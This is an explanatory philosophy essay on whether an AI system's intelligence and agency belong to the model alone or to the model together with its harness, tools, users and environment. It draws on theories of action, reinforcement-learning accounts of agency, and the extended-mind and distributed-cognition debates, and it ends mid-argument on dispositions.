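# Whether AI intelligence depends on environment and human use, and what that means for agency

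## Intelligence, surroundings and agency defined

An AI system that writes software or answers legal questions relies on a lot of outside help. People wrote the text its developers trained it on, engineers built the software that feeds it documents and carries out its commands, and a user tells it what to do. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the resulting intelligence belongs to the AI system alone or to the system and its surroundings together. They also disagree about whether anything so dependent can be an agent, meaning something that acts rather than something that things merely happen in or through.

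"Intelligence" has a minimal meaning in much of this debate. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define it as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. A disposition is a potential that exists even when it is not exercised, as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Intelligence in this sense ranges from very poor performance to the best possible, above some minimum. A rock falls below that minimum for tennis because it cannot play at all. The definition does not require aims or intentions, so a system could be highly intelligent and have no agency. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran suggested this description for current AI at a symposium in May 2026 (Facal, 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*).

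### A coding assistant repairs a fault

Suppose a programmer runs a small online shop, and its login page has begun to reject correct passwords. She opens an AI coding assistant and asks it to find the fault and repair it. The assistant has a notes file left over from earlier work on the shop, a search tool that looks through the shop's code, and a test suite, which is a set of small programs that check whether each part of the shop works. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to one such assistant, lays out the usual course of a job like this. The assistant runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The programmer can interrupt at any point. (Verbs such as "search" and "edit" describe what happens in the software here and settle nothing about agency.)

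The core of the assistant is a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights so that the network gets better at predicting how a text continues. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the examples of "apple", which is one token, and "unbelievable", which is three ("un", "believ" and "able"). For any sequence of tokens, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, *p*(next token | tokens so far). If the text ends "the login fails because the", the model might give "password" a probability of 0.3 and "server" 0.1, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again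 on the longer text. Repeating this step many times produces a whole answer.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) point out in *Inference After Coding Agents* that the same request can lead to different repairs because the draw is random, and that the model keeps no memory from one conversation to the next because its weights do not change during use.

A model on its own produces only text. To search the shop's code, it has to produce text in an agreed format that names the search tool and the words to look for. Other software, called the harness, then runs the search, adds the result to the text, and passes the longer text back to the model. The harness also assembles the model's initial input, including the developers' standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the notes file and the programmer's request. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026)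 reports that the word is used broadly for "everything the model needs and does not itself supply", but that it has no single definition. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the "scaffolding", meaning the instructions and tool descriptions, from the harness proper, which calls the model and decides when to stop. The broad use is more convenient here, but it does not cover everything outside the model. A report from the United Nations University distinguishes the harness from the environment in which the system works. In the example, the search tool is part of the harness, and the shop's code and its tests are part of the environment.

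An instance is one running use of a model, such as a single conversation or task. If the programmer opens a second session while the first is still going, two instances of the same model work on the same shop, each with its own conversation. According to Anthropic, a new session in Claude Code starts without the history of earlier ones. What carries over is the user's written instructions and the notes that the assistant saved, of which the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. The notes give the assistant a continuity that the model lacks. Because whatever carries over is stored outside the model, a researcher can also reset the assistant and run it afresh, which would hardly be possible with a human programmer. Gunsilius and colleagues use such resets to measure how often a coding agent chooses the same analysis. Once the agent has finished analysing a set of data, they reset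 it and replay it with the same instructions on subsamples of the data.

### Four kinds of dependence

The repaired login page owes something to every part of this arrangement, though not the same thing to each.

The assistant depends first on its training. Developers usually train a language model to predict the next token and then adjust it towards responses that people prefer, as Ward (2025) explains in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*. The adjustment uses reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward signal and changes to gain more reward. The reward can come from human preference, but Hugging Face also lists tests that pass or fail as a source, so the assistant may owe some of its skill at repairing code to test suites that its earlier attempts passed or failed.

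What the model can do also depends on the search tool, the test suite and the notes file it works with. Without access to files, it could only comment on code the programmer pasted into the conversation. Smaller changes matter too. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes how an update to the harness can alter which tools are available, what information reaches the model and when the work ends, without changing the model itself.

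Formation and operation are hard to separate. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), developers now train leading models using particular harnesses, and harnesses tend to become simpler as models improve, because training builds into the model what the software used to supply. A search tool can therefore be part of both a model's formation and its operation. If a model trained with a search tool does badly when researchers remove the tool, they cannot infer from that result how a model trained without one would have done.

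The assistant's goals also come from outside it. The programmer's request sets the task, and the developers influence it too. Anthropic warns users that the assistant may follow a rule they never wrote, such as adding a credit line to a saved change, because the harness inserted it. Training presumably shapes what the assistant pursues, but less directly than one might expect, since, as Ward notes, a system trained on a reward need not adopt that reward as its goal. According to the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, who spoke at the symposium that Facal reports, AI agents differ from agents in the philosophical sense because someone else assigns their goals, even though they interact and adapt.

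Finally, the assistant needs outside support to keep running. A provider usually hosts the model on servers in a data centre, while the harness runs on a separate machine. The servers need electricity and maintenance staff. If the provider switches them off in the middle of the repair, the work stops, though the harness, the notes file and the half-edited code remain. A human programmer also needs energy from outside, but a living thing does part of the work of keeping itself going, and some philosophers think this matters.

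An argument about one of these dependences often has little bearing on the others. For instance, evidence that a search tool doubles the number of successful repairs would show that the assistant depends strongly on tools, but it wouldn't explain where the assistant's goals come from.

### Causal and constitutive dependence

In all four kinds, dependence can be causal or constitutive. It is causal when something outside a system affects what the system can do. It is constitutive when something outside the system's usual boundary is part of what has the capacity.

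Barack and Jaegle describe a simple circuit made of a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket. The circuit has the disposition to light a bulb screwed into the socket, but no one or two of its parts have that disposition without the rest. Crediting the battery alone with the power to light bulbs draws the boundary too tightly, because the wire and the socket are also parts of what has that power. For lighting bulbs, the battery's dependence on them is constitutive. If a charger filled the battery last night and has been in a drawer since, the circuit depends on the charger too, because the bulb would stay dark without it. This dependence is causal, because the charger is not part of what lights the bulb.

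A drop in performance after something is removed does not by itself show which kind of dependence is present. The light fails whether the wire or the charger is missing. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa call the step from "this object interacts with a thinker" to "this object is part of the thinking" the "coupling-constitution fallacy". They are criticizing the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the body can be parts of a person's cognitive processes. The same warning applies to software. A failed test changes the assistant's next edit, so the two clearly interact, but the claim that the test suite is part of what repairs the shop needs a separate argument.

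The training text is absent when the model runs, and only the weights it shaped remain, so it resembles the charger in the drawer. An instance, however, is a process running on hardware, so it can't exist without a machine, though any suitable one would do. The notes file is a harder case because it sits outside the model and can be opened in any text editor, yet it holds everything the assistant retains about last week's work.

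Philosophers of human agency already draw the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry summarises work by the philosopher Andrea Westlund, who observes that most traditional accounts of autonomy can accept that people need others to become and remain autonomous. Autonomy is relational in a strict sense only if it consists partly in relationships with others.

### What counts as acting

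The standard account of action comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who published their main statements of it in 1957 and 1963. If a woman turns on a light by flipping a switch and unknowingly alerts a burglar, then on their view "flipping the switch", "turning on the light" and "alerting the burglar" all describe a single event. The event is intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under "alerting the burglar". Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the event is intentional under some description. If her arm rises because someone tickles her in her sleep, the movement is not intentional under any description, so it is not an action.

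Anscombe and Davidson both held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Davidson added a theory of how reasons explain actions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry illustrates with a man called Larry, who goes to Gus the barber, wants a haircut and believes that Gus can give him one. He may also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either pair of desire and belief would make sense of the trip. For Davidson, the haircut is Larry's actual reason because that pair caused him to go. The main rival to causal theories is based on Anscombe's work and centres on the agent's practical knowledge, roughly her own grasp of what she is doing.

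Davidson himself saw that a movement can have the right mental causes without being an action. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, yet he did not act. Defenders of the causal theory therefore require that the mental states cause the movement "in the right way", and they have argued for decades about what that way is. Many now also count intentions as mental states distinct from desires and beliefs.

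Suppose the coding assistant repairs the login page and thereby breaks the password reset page. If the repair was intentional, then breaking the reset page was also something the assistant did, though unintentionally. On Davidson's theory, the repair was intentional only if the assistant has something like a desire and a belief that caused the repair in the right way. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi told the same symposium that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Ward treats agency as one condition of being a person, and finds the evidence inconclusive on whether present systems meet such conditions.

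One classical definition of "agent" in AI, which Gunsilius and colleagues cite, covers anything that can perceive its environment and intervene in it. A coding assistant meets this definition by design, and a thermostat meets it on a generous reading, so the engineers' use of the word does not help to decide the matter.

The standard account also has trouble with animals. Ants build nests and cats stalk birds, and they seem to act in a sense in which a fire burning a log does not. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the beliefs and desires the account requires, which would mean that the cat does not act at all. Many philosophers take this as a sign that the theory is too demanding, at least as an account of agency in general. It may still be right about intentional agency, which would then be one important kind among others, some of them more basic and needing no inner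 representation of a goal. Philosophers have therefore looked for a notion of minimal agency, the least demanding kind, which separates agents from mere mechanisms without requiring reflection or language. Jeff Sebo, another speaker at the symposium, ranks minimal agency lowest of three levels. Intentional agency is above it, and rational agency, the capacity to revise one's beliefs and desires in the light of reasons, is at the top. Language models are hard to place on any such scale because they handle language far better than a cat does, yet it remains open whether they meet the conditions for even minimal agency.

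Experiments can show how strongly an AI system's performance depends on its training, its tools, the people who direct it and the hardware it runs on. Whether any of these dependences, causal or constitutive, counts for or against agency is a separate question, and the answer depends on what agency requires.

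## The view that agency lies in the individual system

On one view, agency depends on how a system is organised internally, and its surroundings supply only inputs and opportunities. The ordinary idea of a capacity supports this view. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) defines agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. Exercising such a capacity requires something to act on, but that thing need not be part of the capacity. A swimmer who moves to the desert can still swim, and a cat in an empty room is still an agent even though it has nothing to stalk.

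A comparison between systems in the same surroundings also supports this view. Suppose an engineer connects a video game to two neural networks in turn. One network names the objects on the screen, and the other presses buttons in ways that raise the score. Both receive the same pixels and need electricity and a computer, but only the button-presser seems to act in the game. Since their surroundings are the same, the difference must come from the networks.

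This comparison supports the view less than it seems to. In Barack and Jaegle's circuit, a fresh battery can determine whether the bulb lights, but the whole circuit has the power to light it. Anyone who locates agency in the individual system therefore has to explain which internal organisation is enough for agency, and why the surroundings are not part of it.

### Dretske's criterion

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a detailed answer in a series of works between 1985 and 1999. He held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and he explained "governed by thought" without assuming language or reflection. As Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, restates the theory, an output of some type B is an action when three conditions hold:

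1. Internal states of some type R are correlated with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states are correlated with E.

The output must also come about through the route that learning established. For example, a caged bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at things as it explores and finds that red pellets taste good. It gradually comes to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. For Dretske, the state now represents the presence of a red pellet, and he was willing to call it a belief.

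The third condition makes the content of the state matter. A shout of "snow!" might set off an avalanche because it is loud, whatever the word means. But the bird's visual state came to control pecking because it correlated with red pellets, so what the state indicates helps explain why it causes pecking.

In this account, the environment is the thing indicated and the source of the pellets that drove the learning, but neither role makes it part of the system that pecks.

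Daniel Dennett objected that Dretske had not explained why learning must make the connection, when evolution or a designer could make it just as well. One reply is that without the learning condition too many things would be agents, including a thermostat, which has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, and the scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discussed whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying by itself and adds that an agent should have some independence from the knowledge its designer built in, but he grants that a full defence would need more. The learning condition would also exclude an ant's nest-building if that behaviour is largely innate, even though ants seem to be clear cases of things that act.

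Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and an artificial thing is not a product of learning. Butlin calls this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks five years earlier.

### Butlin's amendment

Butlin himself objects that Dretske's criterion is too broad. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which each training input comes with the correct output. For each picture, it gave every category a probability, and its weights were then adjusted towards the correct label. After enough pictures, some internal pattern correlates with pandas and, because of that correlation, causes the output "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue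 anything. It performs a function, as does a heart, which is not an agent.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the feedback is a reward, which does not specify the correct output, and the system's output affects its next input. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that in 2015 reached human-level performance on Atari games. Its inputs are the pixels on the screen and changes in the score, and its outputs are joystick moves. A move may bring no immediate reward but still be necessary for a high score later, so the training method has to credit earlier moves for the rewards they made possible.

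DQN does this with estimates called Q-values. Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards discounted. After each move, the method nudges the estimate in the direction of an error:

error = *R* + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. Suppose a player in a hallway can take a coin worth 1 point or fetch a key worth nothing that opens a door worth 10 points. Taking the coin or opening the door ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves the estimate by half the error.

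The first time the player opens the door, the error is 10, so the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time the player fetches the key, the reward is 0, but the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for fetching the key rises to 2.25. The coin can never be worth more than 1. The system now fetches the key instead of taking the coin, because the key leads to opening the door.

Butlin calls this "sensitivity to instrumental value" and makes it the mark of agency. On his "instrumental view", an entity is an agent if and only if it has come to fit certain outputs to certain inputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must respond to information about how outputs change later inputs, and its function must be to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

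Three examples show how the parts of this definition apply. A robot with a hand-written program for crossing a particular maze takes useful intermediate steps, but it isn't an agent because it didn't learn them. A "multi-armed bandit" system learns which of several levers gives the most reward, but it generally isn't an agent either, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation. A system using a method called Monte Carlo control averages the total reward that followed each move over many complete games. It doesn't represent which state a move leads to, but the totals depend on where the moves led, and Butlin considers this enough for agency.

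The account also explains what it is to have a goal. Learning and natural selection both preserve features because of their effects, which gives those features functions and therefore standards they can fail to meet. A pattern in AlexNet can have a function in this sense, but a whole system has a goal only when learning selects its outputs for their contribution to reward across an episode. Enactivists disagree about whether standards with this origin are intrinsic to the system. Butlin does not claim that such a system has a goal in mind, as a person might.

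Butlin's view has the awkward consequence that two systems can play identically though only one is an agent. An engineer could record every move DQN makes and train a second network, by supervised learning, to make the same moves, but only DQN would be an agent. Butlin accepts this because he thinks agency depends on a system's history as well as its present dispositions. For the same reason, he holds that a system is still an agent if engineers "freeze" it after training so that it can no longer learn. He rejects accounts of agency based only on reasoning in the moment because neither AlexNet nor DQN does much of it, so such accounts would not distinguish them.

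This weakens the claim that agency depends on how the system is organised. The imitator could have the same organisation as DQN, including identical weights, and still not be an agent. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, although the sun is not part of the burn. Similarly, Butlin's agents are agents because their outputs changed their surroundings in the past, and the surroundings affected them in turn. The surroundings can be removed once training ends, but an explanation of why the system is an agent has to include them.

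### Searching ahead and acting for reasons

DQN learns which moves are worth making without learning a model of how the game works. Other reinforcement learning systems, such as R-Max, do learn a model. R-Max keeps one table of the predicted state after each action and another of the predicted reward in each state. It calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

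Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which search ahead in this way can act for reasons. They represent facts that favour an action, given their goals, and choose the action on the basis of those facts. If R-Max fetches a key because its table shows that the key leads to the door, then its reason is that the key leads to the door.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that forward search is not enough for acting for reasons. Human brains also calculate likely outcomes when they control the muscles, and nobody can reflect on those calculations or call them to mind. If forward search were enough, such processes might count as acting for reasons too. Dung thinks the reasons have to belong to the system as a whole. He proposes that they do if the system has beliefs that it can combine flexibly and revise in the light of evidence, and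 if it can reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether there is a less sophisticated way of owning a reason.

On a third position, agency of any kind requires looking ahead. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. On a strict reading, DQN would fail this test and R-Max would pass, so even philosophers who look for agency inside the system disagree about which internal feature matters.

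### Dung's five dimensions

Dung responds to this disagreement by giving up the search for a single feature. He describes an agent by its position on five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness* is the tendency to seek out certain states and keep to them despite disturbance. In its minimal form, a system has a goal when attributing the goal helps people to predict or explain its behaviour, a test that Dung takes from Dennett. The higher form requires the system to represent the value of outcomes and choose actions accordingly.
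- *Autonomy* is functioning without intentional intervention from outside. A minimally autonomous system can start its own behaviour, and a highly autonomous one also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
- *Efficacy* is affecting the world directly, without someone else carrying out the action.
- *Planning* is making decisions that depend on one another over time. Following Butlin, Dung requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value.
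- *Intentionality* is acting for reasons, in the demanding sense just described.

Dung discusses chess-playing systems and language models, though not on every dimension. The remaining entries below, including all those for the coding assistant, come from applying his definitions. The chess program is one whose programmers hand-coded its method of searching for moves.

| Dimension | Chess program | Bare language model | Coding assistant |
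|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: "it wants to capture the queen" helps to predict its moves | Minimal: predicting text accurately is the goal that best explains its outputs | At least minimal: it keeps revising the code when tests fail |
| Autonomy | Little: someone sets up the game, and its knowledge is built in | Below the minimum: it produces nothing until someone supplies a prompt, although it has learned a great deal | Someone has to start it, but it can then take many steps unaided |
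| Efficacy | Low: it controls only a virtual board | None: a person has to act on its text | Low to moderate: it changes files directly while the programmer supervises |
| Planning | It searches many moves ahead, but did not learn to do so | Doubtful if its only training was prediction | Present if training taught it to take steps for their later effects |
| Intentionality | None | Not established | Not established: it can write out reasons and revise them, but they may not be what drives its behaviour |

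These profiles cannot always be ranked from less to more agency. The chess program searches further ahead than many animals can plan, but it has none of a cat's ability to develop new preferences. Dung would say that one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. He also holds that a system must have at least minimal goal-directedness to be an agent, because he thinks the other four dimensions mean little without a goal.

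The assistant's profile raises a difficulty for the view that agency lies in the individual system. If the bare model and the assistant use the same weights, the harness alone accounts for the difference in efficacy. A defender can reasonably reply that the individual is the model together with its harness, as a person is a brain together with a body. But then examining the trained network alone will not show how much agency the system has. Dung's definition of autonomy also includes dependence, since a system counts as less autonomous the more it needs other people to intervene.

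### Language models after reinforcement learning

In 2022 Butlin argued that language models trained only on prediction are not agents. The training text is already written, so the model's predictions do not change what comes next, and the model cannot learn to choose words for what they would make possible. In use, each word it produces does become part of its next input, but training has not taught it to exploit this. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, an online forum post that uses a similar criterion, also finds that pure prediction gives a model no apparent incentive to develop instrumental behaviour that extends beyond a single prediction.

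That argument covers only part of how developers now train models. They also use reinforcement learning on human preferences for chatbots, and on multi-step tasks for the models behind coding assistants. Butlin discussed chatbots and more elaborate systems in a later paper, *The agency in language agents*. In its abstract, Butlin concedes that it is not obvious that such systems are agents, since they select outputs by querying language models.

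According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, his verdicts vary with the system. He considers chatbots without fine-tuning borderline cases of agency, because it is unclear whether they learn systematically enough from the text of a conversation. He counts chatbots fine-tuned by reinforcement learning as agents, with a qualification. He also counts the 25 "generative agents" that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each is a character in a simulated town, with a language model, a store of memories and a list of goals. The clearest case is Reflexion, a design in which a language-model system evaluates its own attempts and uses the results later.

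The qualification about chatbots concerns what counts as one output. If each token is an output, a chatbot's early tokens change its later inputs, and a reward for the finished answer can teach it to choose tokens for what they lead to. If the whole answer is one output, and training ends with a reward for it, the arrangement looks more like a multi-armed bandit, which Butlin excludes. According to the slides, he places the sensitivity at the level of tokens and notes that training covers single prompts, not whole conversations.

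Training on long tasks largely removes this problem. Suppose a model is being trained to repair a program. It calls a search tool, reads a file, makes an edit and runs the tests, and it receives a reward only if the tests pass. Opening the right file brings no immediate reward, but it changes the text the model receives next and makes a successful edit possible. If training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely, it reinforces opening the file because of the consequences. Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control, which doesn't represent consequences explicitly, so this training method doesn't need to either. A model trained this way meets both parts of the instrumental view, and it still meets them after the developers freeze its weights.

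So Butlin's criterion counts the current coding assistant as an agent, provided that its training was of this kind. But whether an individual output counts as an action depends on what explains it, and much of what the assistant does may come from imitation. For example, programmers usually run the tests after an edit, and the training text is full of examples of this. If the assistant would have run the tests without reinforcement learning, doing so is hardly an action in Butlin's sense. Comparing the same model before and after that stage of training could show which habits the rewards produced. Like DQN's imitator, a smaller model that learned only by copying records of the assistant's work would not be an agent, even though a user could not tell it apart from the assistant.

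This agency is also minimal. According to the slides, Butlin thinks that even the generative agents probably lack desires, although they represent their goals explicitly. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man whose state of mind causes him to turn on every radio he sees, though he sees nothing good in doing so. This state combines with beliefs to cause behaviour, but it seems too isolated from the man's other concerns to be an ordinary desire. Butlin also requires that desires guide practical reasoning and come from a process that tends to make them cohere. But Park and colleagues fixed their characters' goals in advance. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini think Butlin's requirements are too demanding, and argue that language agents have beliefs and desires on most leading theories of mind. If Butlin is right, these systems can be agents without acting intentionally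 in Davidson's sense.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language model agents should not be treated as normal agents, whatever software surrounds them. Such systems, they say, inherit the faults of the models inside them, including false statements, unpredictability and vulnerability to prompts that defeat their safeguards, and external memory and tools do not fix these faults. This is good evidence against relying on such a system to keep to one goal, but weaker evidence against its agency, because a system can pursue a goal badly. It would lower the system's score for goal-directedness on Dung's dimensions, since that score depends on how well a system keeps to its aim when conditions change.

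### Whether anything is up to the system

Another objection is that a system can learn from consequences without anything being "up to" it. The phrase comes from the philosopher Helen Steward, who defines agents as entities that things can be up to. It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier uses this idea to challenge Luciano Floridi's description of ChatGPT and similar systems as agents without intelligence. She disputes that they lack intelligence and questions whether they are agents.

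van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, turn the idea into a threshold that does not require life or consciousness. What is up to an agent, on their account, always depends on three factors: its accessible history (what this individual has learned and achieved), its adaptive repertoire (the ways in which it can interact with things) and its external environment. Its actions and goals then change these factors in turn.

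An agent must also be able to form new goals as it pursues the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey looking for food learns from others to crack things open with a stone, and may then try this on objects that no other monkey has tried. Someone who knows monkeys can predict roughly what it will do, but not exactly, because its behaviour also reflects its own past.

The environment is prominent in this model, but it is by definition everything that is not part of the agent, so the agent remains an individual.

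Language models of 2024 fell short of the threshold. With the right tools, they could work on a task for some time without human help. One such system, Coscientist, searched the web and controlled laboratory equipment to carry out a chemical reaction a person had requested. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that people still prescribed what these systems should learn and how, and that each system only had to be a good example of its type, not become an individual with its own history. The generative agents are a partial exception. They form plans from their own memories, and their actions alter the memories on which later plans depend, so they arguably have genuine agency within their simulated town. Even there, they retrieved the wrong memories and invented events, and Park and colleagues did not claim that they had genuine agency.

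Today's coding assistant is closer to this threshold than most systems of 2024 because its notes file gives it a little history of its own. However, someone can delete the notes without affecting the model. It is less clear whether the assistant forms new goals. The programmer never mentioned finding the faulty file, but that goal serves her request and ends with the job, whereas the monkey's new interest in cracking things open continues after the meal.

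The claim that nothing is up to such a system could mean that people supply the assistant's basic goals, but this does not distinguish the assistant from an animal. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil allow that designers or, metaphorically, nature set the basic goals of every autonomous system. The claim could also mean that people decide each step, which is usually false. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a puppeteer's beliefs explain a marionette's every movement, but no designer has beliefs about each of a language agent's outputs. The programmer, too, may not know which file contains the fault until the assistant opens it.

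Random variation in the assistant's outputs doesn't strengthen the case for its agency either. If a random draw decides between two repairs, the choice isn't up to the assistant. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require variation that reflects the individual's own past, and the assistant has only a little of this. Their objection is therefore strong against a model that starts every conversation afresh, and it weakens as systems retain more of their past.

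Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, doubt that a threshold for agency is worth looking for. They argue that agency has several dimensions and comes in degrees, and that insisting on one sharp criterion makes it harder to address ethical questions about chatbots. In their view, some AI systems are already social agents, because they respond to social norms and affect human relationships with some autonomy. An AI system that attends business meetings in people's place could change how meetings work, whether or not it has beliefs.

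van Lier and Muñoz-Gil answer that a system with some agent-like qualities still differs in kind from an agent, because people treat the two differently. They rely on machines, but they trust other people to understand why something is wrong. This seems to run two questions together. People adjust to a cat's habits by moving their mugs off the table, and they do not trust it to understand wrongdoing, although van Lier and Muñoz-Gil count it as an agent. How far to trust a system depends on particular abilities and on how reliable they are, which a profile such as Dung's describes better than a yes or no. A threshold is still needed to say what the profile is a profile of, and Dung's own minimum of goal-directedness supplies one.

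## The view that intelligence belongs to a system together with its context

A defender of the individual view can count the harness as part of the coding assistant. But the search tool, the shop's tests and the programmer also contribute to the repair, so one could count them too. Some philosophers think we should, and they attribute the intelligence to a system together with its context.

### Otto's notebook

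The best-known argument for moving the boundary is about people and comes from *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 essay by Clark and Chalmers. The essay begins with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the button does. They argue that if the implant's work would be part of the player's thinking, the button's work should be too, because only the location seems to differ.

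The general rule behind this argument is now known as the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of the thinking if it does something that people would readily call thinking had it happened inside a head. *Extended active inference* reports that Clark has since described the principle as a way to get free of "biochauvinistic prejudices".

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down what he learns. He looks up the museum's address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the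 entry does for him what memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there instead, even if nothing inside his body had been different.

Clark and Chalmers count only some written records as beliefs. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether belief requires this. They expected the internet to fail several of these conditions for most people. They don't think the risk of theft disqualifies the notebook, because drink or a surgeon could interfere with Inga's memory too, and nobody denies that she has beliefs for that reason.

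The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim about processing, which covers the Tetris button, from the claim about beliefs, which she considers more contentious. Someone could accept that a calculator does part of a person's arithmetic and still deny that a notebook contains the person's beliefs.

Both claims apply only to things that play an active part in thinking as it happens. Clark and Chalmers distinguish their position from older theories in which a thinker's history helps determine what her thoughts are about. A language model's training text belongs to its history, so their argument gives no reason to count that text as part of the model's thinking. The search tool and the notes file are better candidates because they affect the work while it is being done.

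### A ship's navigation team

Otto is still the person who believes and walks, however far his mind extends. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a case with no such central person. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he described how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out its position near land. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sighted landmarks through a telescopic instrument and reported the compass bearings by telephone to a recorder, who wrote them in a log. A plotter then drew each bearing as a line on the chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position, and a third line was used to check the other two. The team repeated the cycle every few minutes.

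None of these sailors alone could have fixed the ship's position as often as navigation near land requires. The sailors at the sides had no chart, and the plotter relied on bearings that other people took. In open water, where the ship needs fixes less often, one person can carry out all the steps in turn. The team's ability to keep up near land also depended on the instruments, the chart and the order in which the sailors spoke to each other.

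Hutchins's approach is called distributed cognition. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes it from the extended mind by its unit of analysis. Clark and Chalmers ask when an outside resource becomes part of one individual's mind. Researchers on distributed cognition study how work is coordinated across people and artifacts, and need not assign the result to any individual. The navigation team therefore shows that a group can have a capacity its members lack, but it doesn't show that any individual's mind has been extended.

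### The argument from dispositions

Barack and Jaegle try to turn such cases into a general argument about intelligence, which they apply to people, animals and AI systems alike. It has four steps:

1. Intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks successfully.
2. A disposition belongs to the smallest system that has it, meaning that the whole has the disposition and no smaller part of it does.
3. An agent's performance is generally not preserved when its context varies.
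4. So intelligence belongs to the agent together with the relevant parts of its context, which they call an "agent-in-context".

Their circuit of battery, wire and socket illustrates the second step. Lighting a bulb takes all three parts, so the disposition to light it belongs to them together.

To apply this reasoning to agents, Barack and Jaegle need a way to tell whether something has a disposition. An obvious proposal is the simple conditional analysis, which the philosopher David Lewis stated in 1997:

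System *S* is disposed to give response *R* to stimulus *C* if and only if, were *S* to undergo *C*, *S* would give *R*.

On this analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. The philosopher C. B. Martin found a counterexample, which he called a "fink". A wire might be disposed to conduct electricity but sit beside a device that short-circuits it as soon as it touches a charged battery, so it would not conduct if someone connected it. A different device might make a dead wire live on contact, so the wire would conduct if connected, although it had no disposition to do so beforehand. The conditional is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the disposition.

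Barack and Jaegle give up the analysis but keep half of it, arguing that if a system has a disposition, then some conditional of this kind is true of the system as it actually is. Ordinary wires have no such device attached. Adding one produces a larger system, the wire plus the device, which is not disposed to conduct. A fink is therefore always a change to the system that has the disposition. Nothing can be its own fink, or "autofink" as they call it, because a system that prevents its own response never had the disposition.

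We can therefore test whether something has a disposition by applying the stimulus and changing nothing else. If the response doesn't appear, either the disposition is absent or it belongs to some other system. For example, a battery by itself fails the test for lighting bulbs.

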